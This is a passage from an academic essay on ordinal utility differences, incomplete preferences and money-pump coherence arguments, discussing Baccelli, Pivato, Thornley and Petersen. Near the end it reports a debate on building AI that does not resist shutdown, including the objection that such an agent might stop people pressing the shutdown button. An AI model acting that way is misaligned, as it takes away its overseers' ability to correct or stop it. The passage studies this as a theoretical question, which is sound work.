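Pivato used an ordinal ranking of this kind to illustrate the net gain rule in the 2015 version. Baccelli made such rankings the main subject of *Ordinal Utility Differences*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024. He shows that only some utility differences lack meaning when utility is ordinal, although economists commonly hold that all of them do.

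He starts from a complete ranking of states that a real-valued utility function represents. One change is at least as good as another if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The first change is no loss and the second is no gain.
- Both changes are gains, and the first spans the second, meaning that it starts no higher and ends no lower.
- Both changes are losses, and the second spans the first.

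Among four states of health, poor, fair, good and excellent, going from poor to excellent is a larger gain than going from fair to good, because the first change contains the second. This holds for any utilities that keep the states in order. But the gains from poor to fair and from good to excellent are unranked. With utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the second gain is larger, and with 1, 8, 9 and 10, the first is. These two sets of utilities also give opposite rankings of the overlapping changes from poor to good and from fair to excellent.

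Baccelli counts how often this happens with four distinct options a, b, c and d. They have 24 possible strict rankings. In 8 of these, or one third, the difference between a and b is unranked against the difference between c and d. The two differences are consecutive in four of the 8 rankings and overlap in the other four.

That overstates how much the ordinal relation can compare. In 12 of the 16 rankings that determine the comparison, one change is a gain and the other a loss, so the result gives no information about size. When both changes are gains or both are losses, the ordinal ranking determines the comparison in only 4 of 12 cases.

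### What Baccelli corrects

Baccelli proves that the ordinal relation is a divisible difference preorder. It also satisfies separability and the Archimedean condition from Köbberling's theorem. The family of all ordinal utility functions for the original ranking represents the relation, so a comparison holds if and only if it holds for every function in the family.

This contradicts two remarks in Pivato's 2015 paper, one of which is that chaining implies "that our preferences are not merely ordinal". But every ordinal ranking yields a relation that obeys chaining. This also answers Samuelson's 1938 complaint that the condition was arbitrary, at least for the comparisons that an ordinal ranking settles.

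Pivato's other remark is that the relation derived from an ordinal ranking has no multiutility representation. Baccelli suggests that Pivato may have been thinking of rankings that no real-valued utility function can represent, or may have meant only that the net gain rule doesn't use a representation. But the remark is wrong even on the first reading, because the step functions that represent ordinary preorders also represent this relation for any complete ranking of states. The step function for a state is 1 at that state or better and 0 otherwise. These functions never contradict a comparison in the ordinal relation, and for any unranked pair of changes, some rise more over one change and some over the other. In the health example, the function for "fair" rises more from poor to fair than from good to excellent, and the function for "excellent" does the reverse.

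The step functions work here, though not in the earlier case of the loaves, because under an ordinal ranking two successive steps are never equal unless neither is a gain or a loss. This also means there are no standard sequences of gains or losses, so divisibility and the Archimedean condition hold trivially. The ordinal relation isn't solvable unless all states are equally good, so Pivato's common-core result doesn't apply to it, though the net gain rule does.

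### Completeness as the mark of cardinal utility

The ordinal relation satisfies every necessary condition in Köbberling's theorem except completeness. Baccelli concludes that completeness is "the hallmark—if any—of cardinal utility".

This is right about the list of conditions, but it doesn't mean that we can turn an ordinal ranking into a cardinal utility function just by ranking the remaining pairs. Return to the six levels of welfare, and imagine someone who makes three further judgements:

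- Going from 1 to 2 is a greater gain than going from 4 to 5.
- Going from 2 to 3 is a greater gain than going from 5 to 6.
- Going from 4 to 6 is a greater gain than going from 1 to 3.

The ordinal ranking doesn't settle any of the three questions, so it is consistent with each of these answers, but together the answers violate chaining. Completeness leads to cardinal utility only if the added comparisons also satisfy the other conditions, and Samuelson's doubt about those conditions still applies.

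Baccelli also argues that in Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting and social choice, information about intensity is "not so much absent, as it is ignored". The theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of seemingly mild conditions. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This excludes comparisons of nested differences, which involve at least three options. Baccelli credits the point to Mayston, who in 1974 defined ordinal differences by nesting and argued for relaxing the independence condition to use them.

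### Intensities that need not add up

Gerasimou proved a theorem in 2021, restated by Baccelli, that keeps the completeness Pivato gives up but drops the addition he keeps. Gerasimou assigns each pair of states a number for how strongly a person prefers one to the other, and only the order of these numbers matters. Reversing two changes reverses their ranking. If neither of two successive steps is a loss, the whole move is at least as large as the larger step, but it need not equal their sum, so steps of 3 and 3 could make a move of 4. For a finite set of states, such numbers exist if and only if the ranking of pairs is a complete preorder that satisfies reversal and separability. Baccelli notes that such a ranking may still violate order-free chaining.

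Gerasimou's *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) applies ordinal intensities to social welfare and to the allocation of goods. A planner in this framework can't compare people's utilities and has to rely on their intensity rankings. This avoids assuming that preferences have cardinal strengths, but ordinal intensities can't be added, so the planner can't weigh the total of several small gains against one large loss.

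## Whether incomplete comparisons must be completed, and what this means for coherence arguments

Baccelli argues that completeness is the distinguishing feature of cardinal utility. Pivato shows that someone with incomplete comparisons cannot always reach a cardinal utility function by filling in the missing ones, even when the existing comparisons obey all three rules.

Ordinary rankings never have this problem. Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has an extension that ranks all pairs, and Dushnik and Miller proved in 1941 that a partial order contains exactly the comparisons on which all such extensions agree. Neither result holds for difference preorders. Pivato gives a difference preorder on 24 states that has no complete extension. The six-state relation does have complete extensions, and all of them make one x-step at least as good as one y-step, but the relation itself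 does not contain that comparison.

### Twenty-four states and a cycle

The states form three chains of eight, x₀ to x₇, y₀ to y₇ and z₀ to z₇. All steps along the same chain are equally good. The x-steps might be equal improvements in health, the y-steps equal pay rises and the z-steps equal gains in leisure. Someone then makes three judgements:

- Three x-steps are better than three y-steps.
- Five y-steps are better than five z-steps.
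- Seven z-steps are better than seven x-steps.

These judgements are compatible with the three rules. Each can be read as giving one change a surplus over another, such as three x-steps minus three y-steps. Reversal leaves the surplus unchanged, and when transitivity or either chaining rule combines two comparisons, their surpluses add. Adding the first surplus to itself gives six x-steps minus six y-steps, which causes no conflict, and the chains are too short for any longer run.

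Adding surpluses of different kinds always leaves a mixture of all three kinds of step. The first two judgements, for example, add up to three x-steps and two y-steps minus five z-steps. But no two changes between these states differ by such a mixture. Two changes that differ only by a number of steps either both stay within a chain or both run between the same two chains, so their difference involves at most two kinds of step. The rules therefore never bring the three judgements together. (Pivato's list of comparisons again omits some that CAT\* requires, such as (x₀ → y₀) ≽ (x₃ → y₃), but adding them does no harm.)

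No complete extension can keep the strict comparisons strict. If an x-step were no better than a y-step, then by chaining, three x-steps would be no better than three y-steps, which contradicts one of those comparisons. So an x-step must be better than a y-step. By the same reasoning, a y-step must be better than a z-step, and a z-step better than an x-step, which is a cycle. There is therefore no strong utility function either. The only weak utility functions give all three kinds of step the same value, which turns the three strict judgements into ties.

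The original judgements avoid contradiction only because the chains are short. If each chain had 105 steps, chaining would make 105 x-steps better than 105 y-steps, 105 y-steps better than 105 z-steps, and 105 z-steps better than 105 x-steps. So the relation also can't be embedded in a solvable difference preorder, where chains can always be extended.

### Ignorance of a ranking, or the absence of one

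The example's implications depend on why the comparisons are incomplete. On what Pivato calls the epistemic reading, every comparison has a true answer, but we lack the information to give it. Correct judgements then all belong to one complete ranking, so at least one of the three judgements above must be wrong. Pivato concludes that on this reading the example shows only that the three rules are too weak. We should also add the missing comparison to the six-state relation, because that comparison must belong to the true ranking.

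On the metaphysical reading, some comparisons have no answer even in principle, so there is no reason to expect a complete extension. Pivato adds that if our best model of how different people's gains compare were a relation with no complete extension, that would be evidence for this reading. But the evidence would be weak, because someone who noticed that the three judgements conflict on longer chains would have at least as much reason to doubt one of them as to conclude that the true ranking has gaps.

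The existence of a complete extension does not favour the epistemic reading either. The health and income relation has many complete extensions, one for each way of weighing the two goods, and the comparisons don't determine which, if any, is the true one.

### The threat of a sure loss

Coherence arguments offer a practical reason to complete one's preferences. They are meant to show that anyone who doesn't maximise the expected value of a single utility function is vulnerable to a sure loss, meaning an outcome that is worse in some respect and better in none than another they could have had. Writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as expected-utility maximisers. Since a maximiser ranks every pair of options, the prediction depends on the claim that leaving pairs unranked exposes an agent to such losses.

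Suppose two utility functions represent someone's preferences, and write the utilities of each option as a pair:

A = (2, 1), A− = (1, 0), B = (0, 3).

A is better than A−, but B is unranked against both. A person who holds A may swap it for B, because A isn't better than B, and then swap B for A−, because B isn't better than A−. They end up with less of both utilities than they started with. Someone who added the two utilities would value A and B at 3 and A− at 1, so they would refuse the second swap.

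Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Elliott Thornley, who traces this one to Ruth Chang, points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the person's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. This money pump is therefore weaker than the classic one, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays for a trade because they want it.

Thornley also argues that no theorem makes up for this weakness. The expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern has completeness as an axiom and is not about losses. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it too assumes complete and transitive preferences. A commenter replied with a short theorem showing that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it puts a price on every switch between two possible worlds and cannot be pumped for money. But as the commenter acknowledged,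 an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences.

### Remembering forgone options

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. A person who has given up A for B then keeps B rather than trading it for A−, because A− is worse than A. Keeping B doesn't go against their preferences, since they don't rank B against A−.

The rule never forces anyone to act against their preferences, provided that they know which trades are coming, can predict their own later choices and have transitive strict preferences. With that foresight, they won't move to a point where every remaining option is worse than something they gave up, so the rule always allows some option. They also never prefer a forbidden option to an allowed one, because a forbidden option is worse than something they gave up, and by transitivity anything worse than it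 would be forbidden too.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops this idea into a formal choice rule for whole plans. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule avoid sure losses, even when they are uncertain about the world.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects the use of memory. Once A is gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and a choice should depend only on the options that are still within reach. On this assumption he builds a money pump that does force a loss. We can reproduce it by adding A′ = (1.5, 0.5), which lies between A and A−, and B′ = (0, 2), which is worse than B. The person receives these offers in order and knows all of them in advance:

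1. Take A′, or go on.
2. Take A−, or go on.
3. Take B, or go on.
4. Choose between A and B′.

At the last step A and B′ are unranked, so the person might pick either. At step 3, going on might therefore lead to B′, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B, so a cautious person takes B. The choice at step 2 is then between A− and B, which are also unranked, so the person might again pick either. At step 1, going on might lead to A−, which is worse than A′, and can't lead to anything better than A′. The person therefore takes A′, although they could have had A by refusing the first three offers.

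Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. Someone who has refused B won't take B′, and someone who has refused A′ won't take A−, so going on from step 1 leads to A or B. The dispute is therefore about whether a choice may depend on forgone options. Gustafsson claims that rational people would ignore them. The prediction about AI requires that a capable artificial agent would ignore them too, which doesn't follow even if he is right.

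John Wentworth raised a different objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters for Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. These systems would not rank outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button against outcomes in which nobody does. An agent that had settled on a plan without shutdown might stop people from pressing the button.

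Petersen agreed that unranked options aren't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. But he denied that any complete ranking describes the agent. Suppose the agent is offered A, a slightly better A+, and an option B that it ranks against neither. It might choose either A+ or B. If a complete ranking described the agent, A+ and B would have to be equally good, so the agent would always choose B+, an improved B, when offered A+, B and B+. But it might still choose A+.

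Another commenter pointed out that if an agent holds A and expects to be able to trade B for A+ later, it must first swap A for B or miss a sure gain, so it has a reason to move between two options it doesn't rank. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B. Both points seem right. Memory and planning can protect an agent with incomplete preferences, but they also make its choice between two unranked options depend on what it gave up earlier and what it expects to gain later.

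The argument continued in May 2026, when the post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* linked to Petersen's results.

### From preferences over lotteries to comparisons of differences

Neither Thornley nor Petersen cites Pivato, so any connection between his work and theirs is an inference. The inference relies on a 2004 theorem by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which gives conditions under which a set U of utility functions represents incomplete preferences over lotteries. One lottery is then at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in U. One of the conditions is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportions leaves their ranking unchanged. According to Leonetti's *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (2022), the set is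 essentially unique, meaning that any other set representing the same preferences generates the same functions once we allow added constants, positive multiples, mixtures and limits.

On the half-half lottery reading, such a set also represents comparisons of differences:

(x₁ → x₂) ≽ (y₁ → y₂) ⇔ ½y₁ + ½x₂ ≽ ½x₁ + ½y₂ ⇔ u(x₂) − u(x₁) ≥ u(y₂) − u(y₁) for every u in U.

U is therefore a multiutility representation, and the comparisons obey Pivato's three rules and divisibility. Nobody with such preferences over lotteries could make the three judgements in the 24-state example. Comparisons that obey the rules and divisibility don't necessarily come from such preferences, because Pivato's functions need not take real values, and comparisons of differences involve only even-chance lotteries.

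The person with options A, A− and B fits this description. Their preferences can satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, and their comparisons of differences can satisfy every condition in Pivato's theorem, while U still contains two functions that disagree. Reducing U to a single function requires completeness, which neither theorem establishes. The money pumps support completeness only if forgone options don't matter to later choices.

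Independence is open to question when preferences are incomplete. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) considers the principle that if one lottery is better than another, some possible outcome of the first must be better than some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options.

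Two utility functions are enough to show the problem. An even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) has expected utilities of (2, 2), so it is better than (1, 1) for certain. Yet neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) is better than (1, 1).

The same judgement looks harmless as a comparison of changes. It ranks going from (1, 1) to (0, 4) above going from (4, 0) to (1, 1). The first change loses 1 and gains 3, and the second loses 3 and gains 1. Someone who accepts Lederman's principle can still make this comparison, but can't use the lottery reading to explain what it means.

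### Aryal's group of trade-offs

Aryal links preference differences and money pumps more directly, and cites Pivato. Aryal starts with formal sums of options, such as two of a minus three of b, and counts [a] − [b] as favourable whenever a is at least as good as b. Any sum of favourable differences is also favourable. Aryal then treats two sums as equal if a favourable trade leads from each to the other.

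The last step removes *torsion*, which consists of nonzero elements that become zero when added to themselves some number of times. Strict cycles do not produce torsion, although Aryal says they do and interprets torsion as a money pump, a series of strict improvements that leads back to where it began. If a is better than b, b better than c and c better than a, then favourable trades lead from each option to every other, so the construction has already made all three equal before this step. Torsion never arises, because the earlier step only merges options that lie on a common cycle, and the resulting group has no further relations among the merged options.

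Pivato's framework allows torsion, but torsion doesn't create a money pump there either. In the three-position dial example, a single turn is unranked against no change. If one turn were an improvement, three turns would be too, even though they return the dial to its starting position.

Aryal's claim to have generalised difference preorders fails in the health and income example. Pivato's relation ranks going from (50, 20) to (60, 25) above going from (70, 30) to (75, 32). Aryal's group doesn't, because the step function for (75, 32) is consistent with the ranking of states but rises only over the second change. When the ranking of states is complete, the group contains only the comparisons in Baccelli's ordinal relation.

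### Reasons, choices and behaviour

Pivato's theorem gives no reason to think that a person's judgements ought to obey its rules. Money pumps are of limited help in showing that they should, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, as Thornley points out. Gustafsson's argument against cycles of strict preference does not assume completeness.

The theorem also leaves open how to choose between unranked options. Someone who trades A for B and then B for A− has the same two utility functions as someone who remembers A and refuses the second trade, but they follow different choice rules. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that orthodox decision theory does not cover people with incomplete preferences, although such preferences are common in ordinary life. They propose a criterion that any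 decision theory for such people should meet.

Without a choice rule, the theorem does not predict behaviour. Pivato notes that people's choices in experiments are always complete, because the experimenter asks them to pick something every time. But these choices are often intransitive. He supposes that intransitive choices occur in hard cases, which involve uncertainty, complexity, many attributes or an ethical dilemma, and that choices in "easy" cases would be transitive. The theory could then describe the easy cases, and experiments could test its rules. The experimenter would have to identify the easy cases in advance, because if they were defined as those in which people choose consistently, no result could count against the theory.

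Choice data can contain evidence of incomplete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs of options are unranked. From aggregate choices alone, they derive bounds on how these utilities are distributed across a population. With an instrumental variable, they can also reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. The method concerns rankings of options, though, so it doesn't test Pivato's rules for comparing changes.
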